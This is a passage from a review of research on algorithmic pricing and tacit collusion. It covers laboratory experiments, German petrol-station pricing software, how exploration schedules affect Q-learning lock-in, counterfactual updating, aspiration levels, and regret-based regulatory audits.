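Most experiments in which subjects did not know the payoff function had stopped after about 50 rounds. Friedman and colleagues ran 1,200. Half of their 72 subjects competed in pairs and half in groups of three. Each round lasted four seconds, and subjects met new rivals after every 400 rounds. They did not know how profit depended on output, but after each round they saw the quantities and profits of everyone in their group, which is more than an S-agent sees. The hidden formula was

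profit = 10 + (120 / total output − 10) × own output

Here the price is 120 divided by total output, and each unit costs 10 to produce. The table compares the subjects' median output with three benchmarks.

| Output per person | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Joint-profit maximum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| Price equal to cost | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Median, rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
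| Median, rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Median, rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

At first, subjects competed harder than in the Nash equilibrium. Output then began to fall, and in pairs it fell straight past the Nash quantity. The median profit in pairs over the last 400 rounds was 68.5, half a point below the maximum, for a profit index of 0.98. The mean profit was 56.6, an index of 0.57, so collusion was far from complete in some pairs. In groups of three, the median profit corresponded to an index of only 0.13, although one group colluded perfectly.

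People behaved much the same in the first 50 rounds, which took less than four minutes, as they had in earlier experiments where 50 rounds took over an hour. The number of results they saw therefore seems to have mattered more than the time they had to think.

Friedman and colleagues identified the subjects' rules by estimating the weight of three influences on their changes in output. Imitation moves a subject's output towards the largest in the group, matching moves it towards the rivals' average, and trial and error moves it in whichever direction last raised profit. For imitation and matching, a weight of 1 would mean that the subject closes the whole gap in one round.

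| | Pairs, first 50 rounds | Pairs, last 50 | Threes, first 50 | Threes, last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Matching | 0.01 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.56 |
| Trial and error | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Imitation explains the early competition, because copying the most successful rival raises output, as in Vega-Redondo's model. It involves no aspiration level.

Satisficing fits the decision to abandon imitation better. Friedman and colleagues think that subjects probably stopped imitating because they were dissatisfied with low profits and knew that everyone could earn more. In the last 400 rounds, subjects in pairs also changed their output least often when it was near the collusive level, as satisficers would. But the experiment did not measure what profit subjects considered good enough.

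Unlike S-agents, which search at random, these subjects tended to move towards their rival's last output. If one raised output, the other followed, which punished the increase. If the first then cut back, the other followed again, which amounted to forgiveness. In pairs, the average spell of collusion lengthened from 24 rounds in the first 400-round block to 174 in the third, and the average time to return to collusion after a defection fell from 68 rounds to 14. Groups of three still needed 90 rounds to return to collusion in the third block.

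In a paid quiz after some sessions, all 12 subjects from pairs also recognised that they could raise their profit in a single round by producing more against a rival with low output. None recognised that if the rival produced the Nash quantity, matching it would earn more than producing the maximum. Collusion also weakened near the end of each block, when rivals had little time left to retaliate. A learner that looks only at past profits would have no reason to change its behaviour then.

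### Measuring oneself against the average

Dixon's model of a whole economy predicts collusion when firms aspire to the average profit. In *Learning to collude*, Dixon, Sbriglia and Somma (2006) ran ten sessions with nine or ten students each at the University of York. Every day, each student chose one of six trading rules, such as producing a fixed quantity or copying the rival's output, and that rule competed against the rules of all the other students. At the end of the day, students learned their own profit and the average, which gave them the information they needed to aspire to the average.

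In eight of the ten sessions, average profit over the last ten days was at least 600, on a scale where the Nash outcome gives 576 and full collusion 648. To see how individuals learned, Dixon and colleagues examined 17 subjects from two sessions and counted two kinds of day:

- The subject's profit had fallen but was still above average. This should bother someone who judges by past profit, but not someone who aspires to the average.
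- The subject's profit had risen but was still below average. This should bother only someone who aspires to the average.

They divided each count by the number of times the subject changed rules. They counted 11 of the 17 subjects for whom the second ratio was larger, although their tables show 12. They conclude that aspiration rules describe the subjects better than reinforcement rules do.

This is weak evidence for satisficing. Several of the ratios exceed 1, so they cannot be shares of a subject's rule changes. A subject who was often below average could have a high second ratio without ever responding to the average. Aspiration learning was also not more common where subjects colluded. In the tables, five of nine subjects count as aspiration learners in the session that ended in collusion, compared with seven of eight in the session that ended near the Nash outcome. Dixon and colleagues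 acknowledge that their analysis does not support the prediction that aspiration learners become more cooperative.

The experiment's design may be partly responsible, because Dixon's theorem concerns separate markets with two fixed rivals in each, whereas these subjects all met each other every day. In the collusive session, eight of the nine subjects used the copying rule more than any other, which again suggests that matching matters more than random search.

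### German petrol stations

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know which sellers use pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which petrol stations used it in Germany, where it became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public database in real time, so rivals can observe prices almost as closely as the subjects in Friedman's experiment could observe quantities.

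Two of the economists describe the method in a shorter article with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023). They looked for sudden shifts in four aspects of each station's pricing:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how fast it responded to competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest shifts in at least two of these measures occurred within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017.

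Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as the skill of their managers. To reduce this problem, the economists predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, but presumably does not react to conditions at any one of them.

By this method, adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15 per cent. The effect was much stronger where stations had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher when all the stations had adopted than when none had. Margins did not rise when only some had adopted.

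In an earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) report that in markets with two stations, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 per cent, when both stations adopted the programs, but did not change when only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted, which Assad and colleagues interpret as the time the programs needed to learn tacit collusion. Simulated Q-learners that reprice hourly usually need much longer, but software vendors say that their programs first train on historical data.

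Once both stations had adopted, each also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. An immediate response to a rival's price looks more like matching or punishment than like a satisficer's response to poor profits. The stations also differed from the audited Q-learners, which started price wars after price rises as well as cuts.

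The estimates changed with the method. In 2020, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose by 28 per cent for pairs of adopters. The 2021 version used three aspects of pricing instead of four, classified about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, and estimated the average effect of adoption at 9 per cent. The finding that margins rise only when all competitors adopt is therefore more reliable than the size of the increase.

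### What prices cannot reveal

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) presents the German results as strong evidence that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. The data do not establish this, because they do not identify the algorithm a station used, and a sudden shift in pricing could occur when a station adopts a program with fixed rules as easily as when it adopts one that learns.

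Fixed rules can raise prices too. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, analyse retailers that reprice automatically at different speeds. In their model, all firms' prices can rise without collusion when one firm has faster technology. Lee also cites evidence of repricing on Amazon that is consistent with tacit collusion, but the software involved is simpler and adjusts a price in response to rivals.

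A difference in pricing speed does not easily explain the German results, since margins stayed the same when only one of two stations adopted the software. But a fixed instruction to match price cuts could produce the same pattern, softening competition only once both stations' programs followed it. The year's delay before margins rose is easier to explain by learning than by a fixed rule, though the software may not have done the learning. Station managers may have learned to trust it with more decisions, or vendors may have revised it.

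Researchers also cannot tell from prices whether a program explored, because a price chosen at random looks the same in the database as one chosen in response to a forecast. They cannot test for satisficing without each station's profits, and the database records prices but not sales. Testing for retaliation instead would miss "naive collusion", in which no seller punishes another. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can persist in this way.

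*Predictable Prices Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that German petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre after the country's noon rule for fuel prices took effect on 1 April 2026, with no significant change for diesel. The effect was strongest immediately after the reform and then weakened. Because the estimated rise is larger than the 3.2 cents that Assad and colleagues attribute to both stations adopting pricing software, studies of such software that use data from this period will have to separate the two effects.

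### Shared pricing software

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) observes that direct field evidence on pricing algorithms is still scarce, and much of it concerns competitors that use the same supplier. The study found that among companies bidding to sell electricity from batteries, bids constructed by the same software provider moved together more closely than bids from different providers. It also cites Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that a shared pricing algorithm in rental housing took competitors' profits into account.

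In both cases, one supplier can coordinate its customers directly, by using information from all of them or by giving them similar instructions. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. Because the prices come from a common source, separate agents don't have to discover coordination by trial and error, and satisficing isn't needed to explain it.

Most of the well-known lawsuits concern shared pricing software. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 suits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, and describe a similar action against Las Vegas hotels over a program called Rainmaker. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, lists allegations in markets including health insurance, potatoes and poultry. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, on which the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled in July 2026, also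 concerns shared pricing software. According to *Learning to Charge More*, the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts up to 2025 all rested on an alleged agreement between competitors. Independent learners that reach high prices without communicating make no such agreement.

The German stations could belong to either group. Harrington (2024) reports that many of them adopted software from a single company, a2i Systems. If two neighbouring stations both used it, their prices may have risen together because of what the supplier built into the product, not because two programs had learned to coordinate. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software that petrol stations use, which would show how often local rivals share a supplier.

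## What exploration schedules do to lock-in

Researchers cannot tell from fuel prices whether a pricing program was experimenting. In a simulation, they set the exploration schedule themselves, so they can test whether sellers still lock in when they explore for longer or at different times. The schedule matters mainly for Q-learners, which explore on schedule however high their payoffs are and start to resemble satisficers only when the schedule ends. An aspiration learner instead searches when a payoff falls below its aspiration.

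### Why fading exploration is suspect

In the first Q-learning example, the seller's estimates after joint high prices are 30 for the high price and 19.85 for the low price, and it values the situation that follows an undercut at 15. Suppose its rival would never respond to an undercut, and the seller returns to the high price after each experiment. The first experiment slightly lowers the estimate for undercutting, because the update uses the outdated 15. Each return to the high price corrects the 15 a little. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it takes 33 experiments before undercutting has the higher estimate.

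A seller whose exploration fades may never make that many. In the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried in 2020, the exploration rate after t rounds is e^(−0.00001t). From about round 732,000, a seller with two prices can expect to experiment with undercutting fewer than 33 more times. After 850,000 rounds, the average learning time, a seller with 15 prices can expect to pick any particular price at random only 1.4 more times. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso point out that this decay stabilises the high price but also removes the experience that would test it.

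The many experiments at the start do not make up for this, because the rival is experimenting too. Frick notes that a collusive strategy cannot be the best reply to a rival that prices at random, since such a rival does not punish deviations. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, bases a full explanation on simultaneous experiments. The sellers form their first estimates while everyone is exploring, and the errors persist because learning corrects them slowly. When both exploration rates fall together, neither seller discovers that it could gain by deviating alone, and prices can settle far above the competitive level. Lambin derives this for a simplified exploration procedure and compares it with a replication of the simulations by Calvano and colleagues. On this account, the price wars after an undercut come from the same learning process and do not keep prices high.

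Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that sellers without memory earned little more than competitive profits, but Lambin reports that such sellers also reach high prices in the same market.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, similarly argue that imperfect exploration could be why learning algorithms quickly reach seemingly collusive outcomes in electricity storage. Their learners buy and sell stored power to maximise profit, and observe only past market prices and their own payoffs. An early summary, *Algorithms in Power Markets*, describes them as Q-learners that each run a fleet of batteries for many households. In its comparison of remedies, adding a participant that tried to maximise social surplus barely changed the outcome. Giving each small generator its own independent algorithm worked better, as did having a market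 participant discipline the algorithms while they were still learning. Neither remedy shows the effect of exploration alone, because the first also adds competitors and the second changes the profits from exploring.

Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, changed exploration itself and found that more thorough exploration made seemingly collusive learners more competitive.

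### Exploration that never stops

Permanent exploration can help distinguish between two explanations for a high price. If sellers keep the price only because they have not tested the alternatives, continued testing should bring it down. If the price is the best reply to the rival's strategy, it is more likely to last.

Meylahn and Schäfer hold both the exploration rate and the learning rate constant in the Prisoner's Dilemma with one-period memory, because a program used in a changing market probably has to keep exploring. Their learners never settle permanently, since an unlucky run of experiments can always overturn what they have learned. If the learning rate is small enough, the learners keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure the share of time the learners spend cooperating instead of the probability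 that they converge on cooperation. This share also matters more to buyers, because their losses grow with the time that prices stay high. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture that the long-run share is the same from every starting point.

To predict the share, they compare how stable two strategies are: always defecting, and win-stay, lose-shift, which is here a strategy that Q-learning arrives at. A learner abandons a strategy when its two estimates change order in one of the four possible situations. This is most likely in the situation where the gap between the estimates is smallest, so the strategy whose smallest gap is larger should last longer.

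Suppose that joint high prices in the two-price market earn each seller 4 instead of 3, and that the discount factor is 0.8. Without exploration, a seller facing win-stay, lose-shift gets 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 from two rounds at the high price. If it undercuts, it gets 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.8 over the same two rounds, after which both sellers return to the high price. Undercutting therefore loses it 1.4. If both sellers always charge the low price, a seller that raises its price for one round loses only 1, because it earns nothing instead of 1. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore harder to dislodge than always charging the low price.

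In general, the two smallest gaps are equal at a critical discount factor of

δ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}

Cooperation should dominate above this value. For the market just described, with T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, the formulas give these results:

| Exploration rate | Smallest gap, win-stay, lose-shift (δ = 0.8) | Smallest gap, always low | Critical discount factor |
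|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.15 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.00 | above 1 |

The more often the rival picks prices at random, the less its next price depends on what the seller did, and the less the seller gains by cooperating. At a discount factor of 0.8, the low price becomes the better choice once the exploration rate passes about 0.07. At an exploration rate of 0.2, the low price is the better choice whatever the discount factor.

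Stability is a stricter test than equilibrium. Without exploration, win-stay, lose-shift is already an equilibrium in this market at a discount factor of ⅓, half the critical value for stability. In the original two-price market, where joint high prices earn 3, that critical value is 1.5 even without exploration. Discount factors can't exceed 1, so always charging the low price is more stable there however patient the sellers are.

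Meylahn and Schäfer checked the formula against simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, each with ten starting points and 200 million rounds. They scored its predictions with the macro F1 measure, which accounts for missed cases and false alarms for both outcomes. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95, although it ignores the learning rate and differences in how much the estimates fluctuate.

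It scored about 0.95 in predicting whether both players defect in most rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 in predicting whether both cooperate in most rounds. Near the boundary, one player often cooperates while the other defects. Even two players that never abandon win-stay, lose-shift don't always cooperate, because their experiments interrupt it. With an exploration rate of 0.1, both cooperate in 82 per cent of rounds.

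These scores apply to exploration and learning rates between 0.1 and 0.2. At lower rates, the outcome often still depended on the starting point after 200 million rounds, or almost 23,000 years of hourly pricing. A small amount of permanent exploration may therefore rule out lock-in in theory, yet lock-in could still last as long as any market does.

### Why noise can help cooperation or break it

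Random disturbances push learners out of both low and high prices, and learners spend more time at whichever they leave less often. If two sellers stay at low prices for an average of 10,000 rounds and at high prices for an average of 40,000, they spend 80 per cent of their time at high prices. If extra noise cuts both averages to 5,000 rounds, that share falls to 50 per cent.

The learning rule partly determines whether agents leave high or low prices more easily. An accidental high price can make aspiration learners dissatisfied with low prices, but it strengthens a memoryless Q-learner's preference for low prices.

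Noise can also come from small samples. Some learners collect a batch of rounds before each update, and smaller batches make their estimates fluctuate more. Meylahn and Schäfer cite a finding by Barfuss and Meylahn that such fluctuations can help Q-learners cooperate. Geng and colleagues show that the noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the noise. In their simulations of a Stag Hunt, a game in which joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria, learners that started out defecting moved to cooperation sooner when batches were small.

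When exploration is rare and both players learn from one shared table, cooperation takes up the larger share of time in that game in the long run if R + S exceeds T + P. Under this condition, cooperating has the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. No Prisoner's Dilemma meets it, because T is always greater than R and P is always greater than S. Noise can favour cooperation there only if something else, such as memory of the last round, makes cooperating worthwhile.

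A changing environment can do the same. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players' choices affect whether their surroundings prosper or decline. Their learners use an actor-critic method with a bonus for randomness, whose weight is η. If D is the amount by which the value of defecting exceeds that of cooperating, the learner's preference for defecting, z, changes at the rate

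dz/dt = D − ηz

The second term makes old preferences fade gradually. If D stayed at 1, the learner would end up cooperating 12 per cent of the time with η at 0.5 and 27 per cent with η at 1. This cooperation helps preserve the prosperous environment, which makes cooperating more valuable to learners that give enough weight to future rewards. At intermediate levels of exploration, defection is no longer stable, and learners can reach cooperation from every starting point. With very large η, they would choose at random.

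This result does not carry over directly to the standard pricing market, where demand does not depend on past prices.

### Exploring for longer

The simplest change is to let exploration fade more slowly, but the evidence for it is mixed. Abada and colleagues found that more thorough exploration made learners more competitive. In Calvano and colleagues' 2020 simulations, however, three sellers earned more when they explored for longer and learned more slowly. If all sellers slow down together, they still experiment at the same time and have longer to learn how their rivals respond.

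When exploration decays slowly, a seller spends a long time pricing at random. In the middle of the range above, it does so for a total of about 100,000 rounds, or 11 years of hourly prices. Decay ten times slower would make that 114 years. For this reason, *Learning to Charge More* assumes that firms stop experimenting at a fixed date, and shows that high prices can be stable afterwards. Den Boer and colleagues add that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

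A permanent minimum exploration rate keeps reducing sellers' earnings. In the market where joint high prices earn 4, two sellers using win-stay, lose-shift with an exploration rate of 0.1 average about 3.6, or 10 per cent less. High rates can also raise prices directly. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found that more exploration among memoryless sellers first lowered the collusion index and then raised it. The index rose because sellers that choose at random often pick high prices.

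*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) examines whether sellers would accept the cost of exploration by treating the choice of settings as a game between the programs' designers. Each designer picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor from ten values each, and two Q-learners then compete for 40,000 rounds. A designer's payoff is the average profit over all of those rounds, including any profit lost to exploration. Simulating all million combinations revealed a single equilibrium, in which both designers choose an exploration rate of 0.278. Prices then fluctuate and average only slightly above the competitive level.

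This suggests that self-interested firms might keep exploring without being told to. But the equilibrium discount factor is only 0.22, and such impatient sellers would struggle to sustain high prices at any exploration rate. Carissimo and colleagues also conclude that fading exploration is not a best response, although the designers in their simulation could choose only fixed rates.

### Starting again

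A seller could also return to random pricing from time to time. The closest evidence concerns a simpler kind of seller, which fits a demand curve to its own past prices and sales and then charges the price that would maximize profit on that curve. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies such sellers after an initial phase of independent random prices. The curve leaves out rivals' prices, which can mislead the seller.

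Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sells 10 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price) units. The competitive price is 3.33 and the joint-profit price is 5. If the two prices always rise and fall together, sales in a seller's own records equal 10 − (own price), and 5 looks like the best price.

Baek and colleagues prove that sellers end up with prices above the competitive level if they first explore around similar prices on the same side of that level. Their later adjustments then go in the same direction, even if they did not start out moving together. With two sellers, exploring again around the final prices leads to high prices even if the first exploration was not around similar prices on the same side.

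Baek and colleagues cite two studies in which similar sellers that keep experimenting independently and indefinitely reach the competitive price. However, *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) finds that correlated experiments can push prices above that price.

In the rematching experiment of Calvano and colleagues, trained Q-learning sellers soon regained most of their profits with new partners. This suggests that a restart that kept the old estimates might interrupt high prices only briefly. Each restart would also require a spell of random prices, so a seller would have little reason to restart unless the market seemed to have changed.

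### Exploring at different times

If simultaneous experiments are the problem, sellers could experiment at different times. Conjeaud and colleagues test a related change, in which sellers update their prices at random moments. When one seller updates, the other updates at the same moment with probability q.

Among memoryless sellers, collusion disappeared when updates were independent. These sellers can leave the low price only by changing their prices together. In one run, Conjeaud and colleagues switched from simultaneous to independent updates after 100,000 rounds, and the sellers stopped returning to joint high prices. The results with simultaneous updates also support Lambin's claim that sellers without memory can reach high prices in this kind of market.

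Sellers with memory were affected less, and how much less depended on what they could observe. If they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, they colluded only when the sellers' updates were closely matched in timing. Sellers that saw the rival's current price kept a high index even when updates were fully independent, and they still responded to price cuts by cutting their own prices.

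Random timing costs a seller little and prevents rivals from scheduling price cuts for moments when the seller is slow to respond. But sellers also benefit from watching current prices, which undoes much of the effect of random timing. Regulation can make timing less random too. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, and Conjeaud and colleagues cite several studies that link the rule to higher prices and tacit collusion.

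Ending simultaneous exploration does not always lower prices. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing* reports that two learners exploring at once get stuck at an intermediate outcome, but a learner facing a rival with a fixed rule can learn to cooperate all the time. The seller with the fixed rule often earns more than it would with a learning program, so it has a reason not to explore. When the products are very similar, pairing a learner with a fixed-rule rival leads to cycles of undercutting.

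### Testing the undercut directly

A seller could experiment by deliberately undercutting a settled rival and learning from the result. High starting estimates come close to this because they make a seller try every price, but the sellers that Calvano and colleagues trained this way still charged high prices. They tried these prices early, while the rival was still working through its own, so they learned little about how a settled rival would respond.

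How long a seller tests a lower price also matters. In the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, undercutting for a single round usually lost money, although longer plans were profitable. A seller that tested one round at a time would therefore usually conclude that the high price was best. The sellers in that audit were not learning, and a rival that kept learning could respond to a long test and reduce the gain.

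Even so, a seller built to maximise profit has a reason to run such tests without a regulator asking for them, but a satisficing seller has none as long as its profit meets its aspiration.

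## Objectives and update rules that prevent lock-in

A seller can learn that undercutting is profitable without trying it. If it sees its rival's price and knows how many customers a lower price would have attracted, it can calculate the profit it missed. Counterfactual updating builds this calculation into the learning rule, so the seller revises its estimates for all prices after every round, including those it did not charge.

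### Learning from prices not charged

Suppose that both sellers in the two-price market have long charged the high price. They value it at 3.00 and the low price at 2.90, with a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. Q-learners that do not explore would leave the 2.90 untouched for ever. With counterfactual updating, each seller works out that the low price would have earned 5 against this rival:

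new estimate for the low price = 0.9 × 2.90 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.11

The estimate for the high price stays at 3.00, so both sellers switch to the low price. In the next round the low price earns 1 and the high price would have earned nothing, so the estimates fall to 2.90 for the low price and 2.70 for the high price. The low price keeps the higher estimate because it earns more than the high price whatever the rival charges. In the earlier coupling example, which began with the same estimates, the estimate for the high price didn't change while nobody was charging it, and the sellers went back to it. Here that estimate keeps falling. Even sellers that began with an estimate of 0 for the low price would abandon the high price after nine rounds.

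Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two sellers of an identical product that cost 2 to make and that customers would buy at any price up to 10. The competitive price was 2.03 or 2.13, depending on the equilibrium. The sellers cared only about current profit and started with profit estimates higher than they could ever earn, which made them try many prices. With counterfactual updating, all 100 runs settled at 2.13 after about 105 rounds. When the sellers updated only their estimate for the price they had charged, the median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06.

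These results have a theoretical basis. Asker and colleagues prove that short-sighted sellers with exact counterfactual updating can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, while sellers without it can settle at any available price. Banchio and Mantegazza show that in a two-price version, the learners converge to the competitive outcome from every starting point.

The calculation requires the seller to know its own cost, its rival's price and the demand at every price it might have charged. Asker and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that assumes only that lowering a price never reduces sales. A seller that sold nothing at 8 can infer that it would also have sold nothing at 9, and lower an inflated estimate for that price. The rule removes many of the inflated estimates for high prices early on, but the seller still doesn't learn from it how many customers it would win by undercutting. Final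 prices ranged from 2.03 to 3.84.

Both rules work much less well when sellers care about the future and remember the last round's prices.

| What the seller updates | Final price, current profit only | Median final price, discount factor 0.95 and memory |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 (median) | 10.00 |
| Also other prices, knowing only that demand slopes down | 2.03 to 3.84 (range) | 7.50 |
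| Every price, exactly | 2.13 (all runs) | 6.25 |

In the first Q-learning example, staying at the high price was worth 30, and the seller valued the situation after an undercut at 15. With counterfactual updating, the seller learns that undercutting would earn an immediate profit of 5, but it will undercut only if it values the situation afterward at more than about 27.8. It cannot correct its estimate of 15 without undercutting and reaching that situation. Counterfactual updating therefore tests the part of the estimate that depends on customers, but not the part that depends on the rival's response.

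Short-sightedness also stops learners from returning to a jointly profitable outcome. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) describes this effect among bidders, who gain when both bid low. Once both have raised their bids, the old bid would always lose to the rival's current one. Counterfactual updating therefore quickly lowers the old bid's estimated value, although both bidders would do better if they returned to it together.

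### What counts as good enough

An aspiration learner keeps no estimates of other actions, so counterfactual profits can influence it only through its aspiration level. A fixed level does not keep prices competitive. Two S-agents with fixed aspirations behave as follows in the two-price market.

| Fixed aspiration of both sellers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 1 | Lock-in at the high or the low price |
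| Above 1, up to 3 | Lock-in at the high price |
| Above 3, up to 5 | No lock-in; each charges the high price in 3/8 of rounds |
| Above 5 | No lock-in; each charges the high price in half of rounds |

Sellers with low aspirations accept the competitive outcome, but they also accept the high price. Very high aspirations end the lock-in, but prices still average well above the competitive level because the sellers keep choosing at random.

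The aspiration has to depend on the rival's price. Suppose each seller aspires to the most it could have earned against the price its rival just charged. That aspiration is 5 against the high price and 1 against the low one. When both charge the high price, both fall short of their aspirations and keep searching. If one undercuts the other, the undercutter is satisfied with its 5, but the seller it undercut searches until it charges the low price too. The search ends only when both charge the low price, because only then are both satisfied.

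To adopt such a standard, a seller would need the same knowledge of demand as with counterfactual updating, and it would have little reason to do so. If two sellers adopted it, each would earn 1 instead of 3. If only one did, it would in effect become the deliberate undercutter from an earlier example, whose advantage over an S-agent lasted only until the S-agent's aspiration fell.

A seller could instead set its aspiration at its rival's last profit, which requires no knowledge of demand. Both sellers are then satisfied whenever their profits are equal, whether the price is high or low, but rare accidents favour the low price. If one seller accidentally undercuts, the other falls behind and searches until it matches the cut, whereas a seller that accidentally raises its price from the competitive level falls behind and comes back down. The owner again has little reason to choose this rule,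 because beating a rival doesn't make up for both sellers' profits falling to a third of their former level.

Kimbrough and Murphy (2009), in *Learning to Collude Tacitly on Production Levels by Oligopolistic Agents*, found that the measure of success also matters for another kind of search, a simple exploration rule called Probe and Adjust. Simulated firms that used this rule to choose how much to produce reached either the Cournot equilibrium (the competitive benchmark when firms choose quantities) or the monopoly outcome, depending on which measure they used.

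A firm can move its output in opposite directions depending on whether it judges an experiment by its own profit or by combined profit. Suppose two firms each produce 0.25, and each unit earns 1 minus total output. If one firm raises its output to 0.26, its own profit rises from 0.125 to 0.1274, while combined profit falls from 0.25 to 0.2499. The firm will expand further if it judges by its own profit, but reverse if it judges by combined profit. Own profit is a safe measure only if the firm can isolate the effect of its own change, however. The trial-and-error firms that Huck and colleagues studied also judged by their own profits, and they colluded because they all changed output at the same time.

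### Regret and an audit for it

The aspiration that followed the rival's price asked sellers to have no regrets about a single round. Computer scientists usually measure regret over many rounds, by comparing what an agent earned with what its best fixed action would have earned against the same rival moves:

average regret = highest average profit from any one price − average profit earned

If two sellers always charge the high price, each earns 3 a round but would have earned 5 by always undercutting the other, so each has an average regret of 2. When both charge the low price, regret is zero. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret approaches zero, whatever the rival does. This is a stronger guarantee than SALT's, which covers only the safe payoff, and that is less than sellers earn when both charge the high price.

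Swap regret, also called calibrated regret, sets a stricter benchmark than the single best price. It compares what the seller earned with what it would have earned under a rule that replaces each price it charged with another, such as "whenever you charged 8, charge 7". A no-swap-regret algorithm guarantees that no such rule would have earned the seller much more on average.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators audit sellers for swap regret. An example shows why they reject the weaker measure. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuation of each product is a random number between 0 and 1. Seller 2 always charges 0.66, well above the competitive level. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

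Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer this way. The best single price would have earned about 0.177, so the seller has no ordinary regret, but it does have swap regret, because charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66 would have earned about 0.191. In the ordinary regret calculation, its extra profit from recognising some buyers offsets the profit it loses by not competing for the rest.

The auditor uses a record of the prices charged, the resulting sales and the probability with which the program chose each price, so it does not need the program's source code. If a program charges some price in one round out of a hundred, the auditor can use the sales in those rounds to estimate what that price would have earned in the others. The original test therefore requires sellers to try every price occasionally. Hartline and colleagues show that any algorithm with low regret can add these trials with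 little loss of profit.

The audit holds rivals' prices fixed, so it does not distinguish between a high price that survives because rivals would punish an undercut and one that survives because nobody has tried undercutting it. Sellers fail in either case, as Hartline and colleagues intend. They regard it as collusion if a seller rejects a profitable price because it expects its rivals to respond, and they consider learning rules that account for such responses problematic for pricing. If every seller passes the audit, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium in which sellers may react to shared information such as the day of the week.

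Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that sellers try every price, since a shop may have good reasons never to charge 3.00 instead of 2.99. For untried prices, the refined test assumes the highest regret that the data allow, and the seller passes if even that is low. This shifts the burden of proof onto sellers locked in to a high price. A seller that has charged only the high price has no data showing that undercutting would have been unprofitable, and it cannot use that lack of data as a defence.

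The audit can still miss collusion when the auditor knows only a range for the seller's cost, because the seller passes if its prices make sense for any cost in that range. In the standard market of Calvano and colleagues, where a unit costs 1, the joint-profit price is 1.925. If a unit cost about 1.53, that price would be a seller's best reply to a rival charging the same. An auditor whose range included 1.53 would therefore pass a perfect cartel. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learners that had reached high prices. The test showed high regret when the permitted range was narrow and close to the true cost, but low regret when the range extended far above that cost. They conclude that a regulator may have to investigate which costs are reasonable in a given market.

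### High prices without threats

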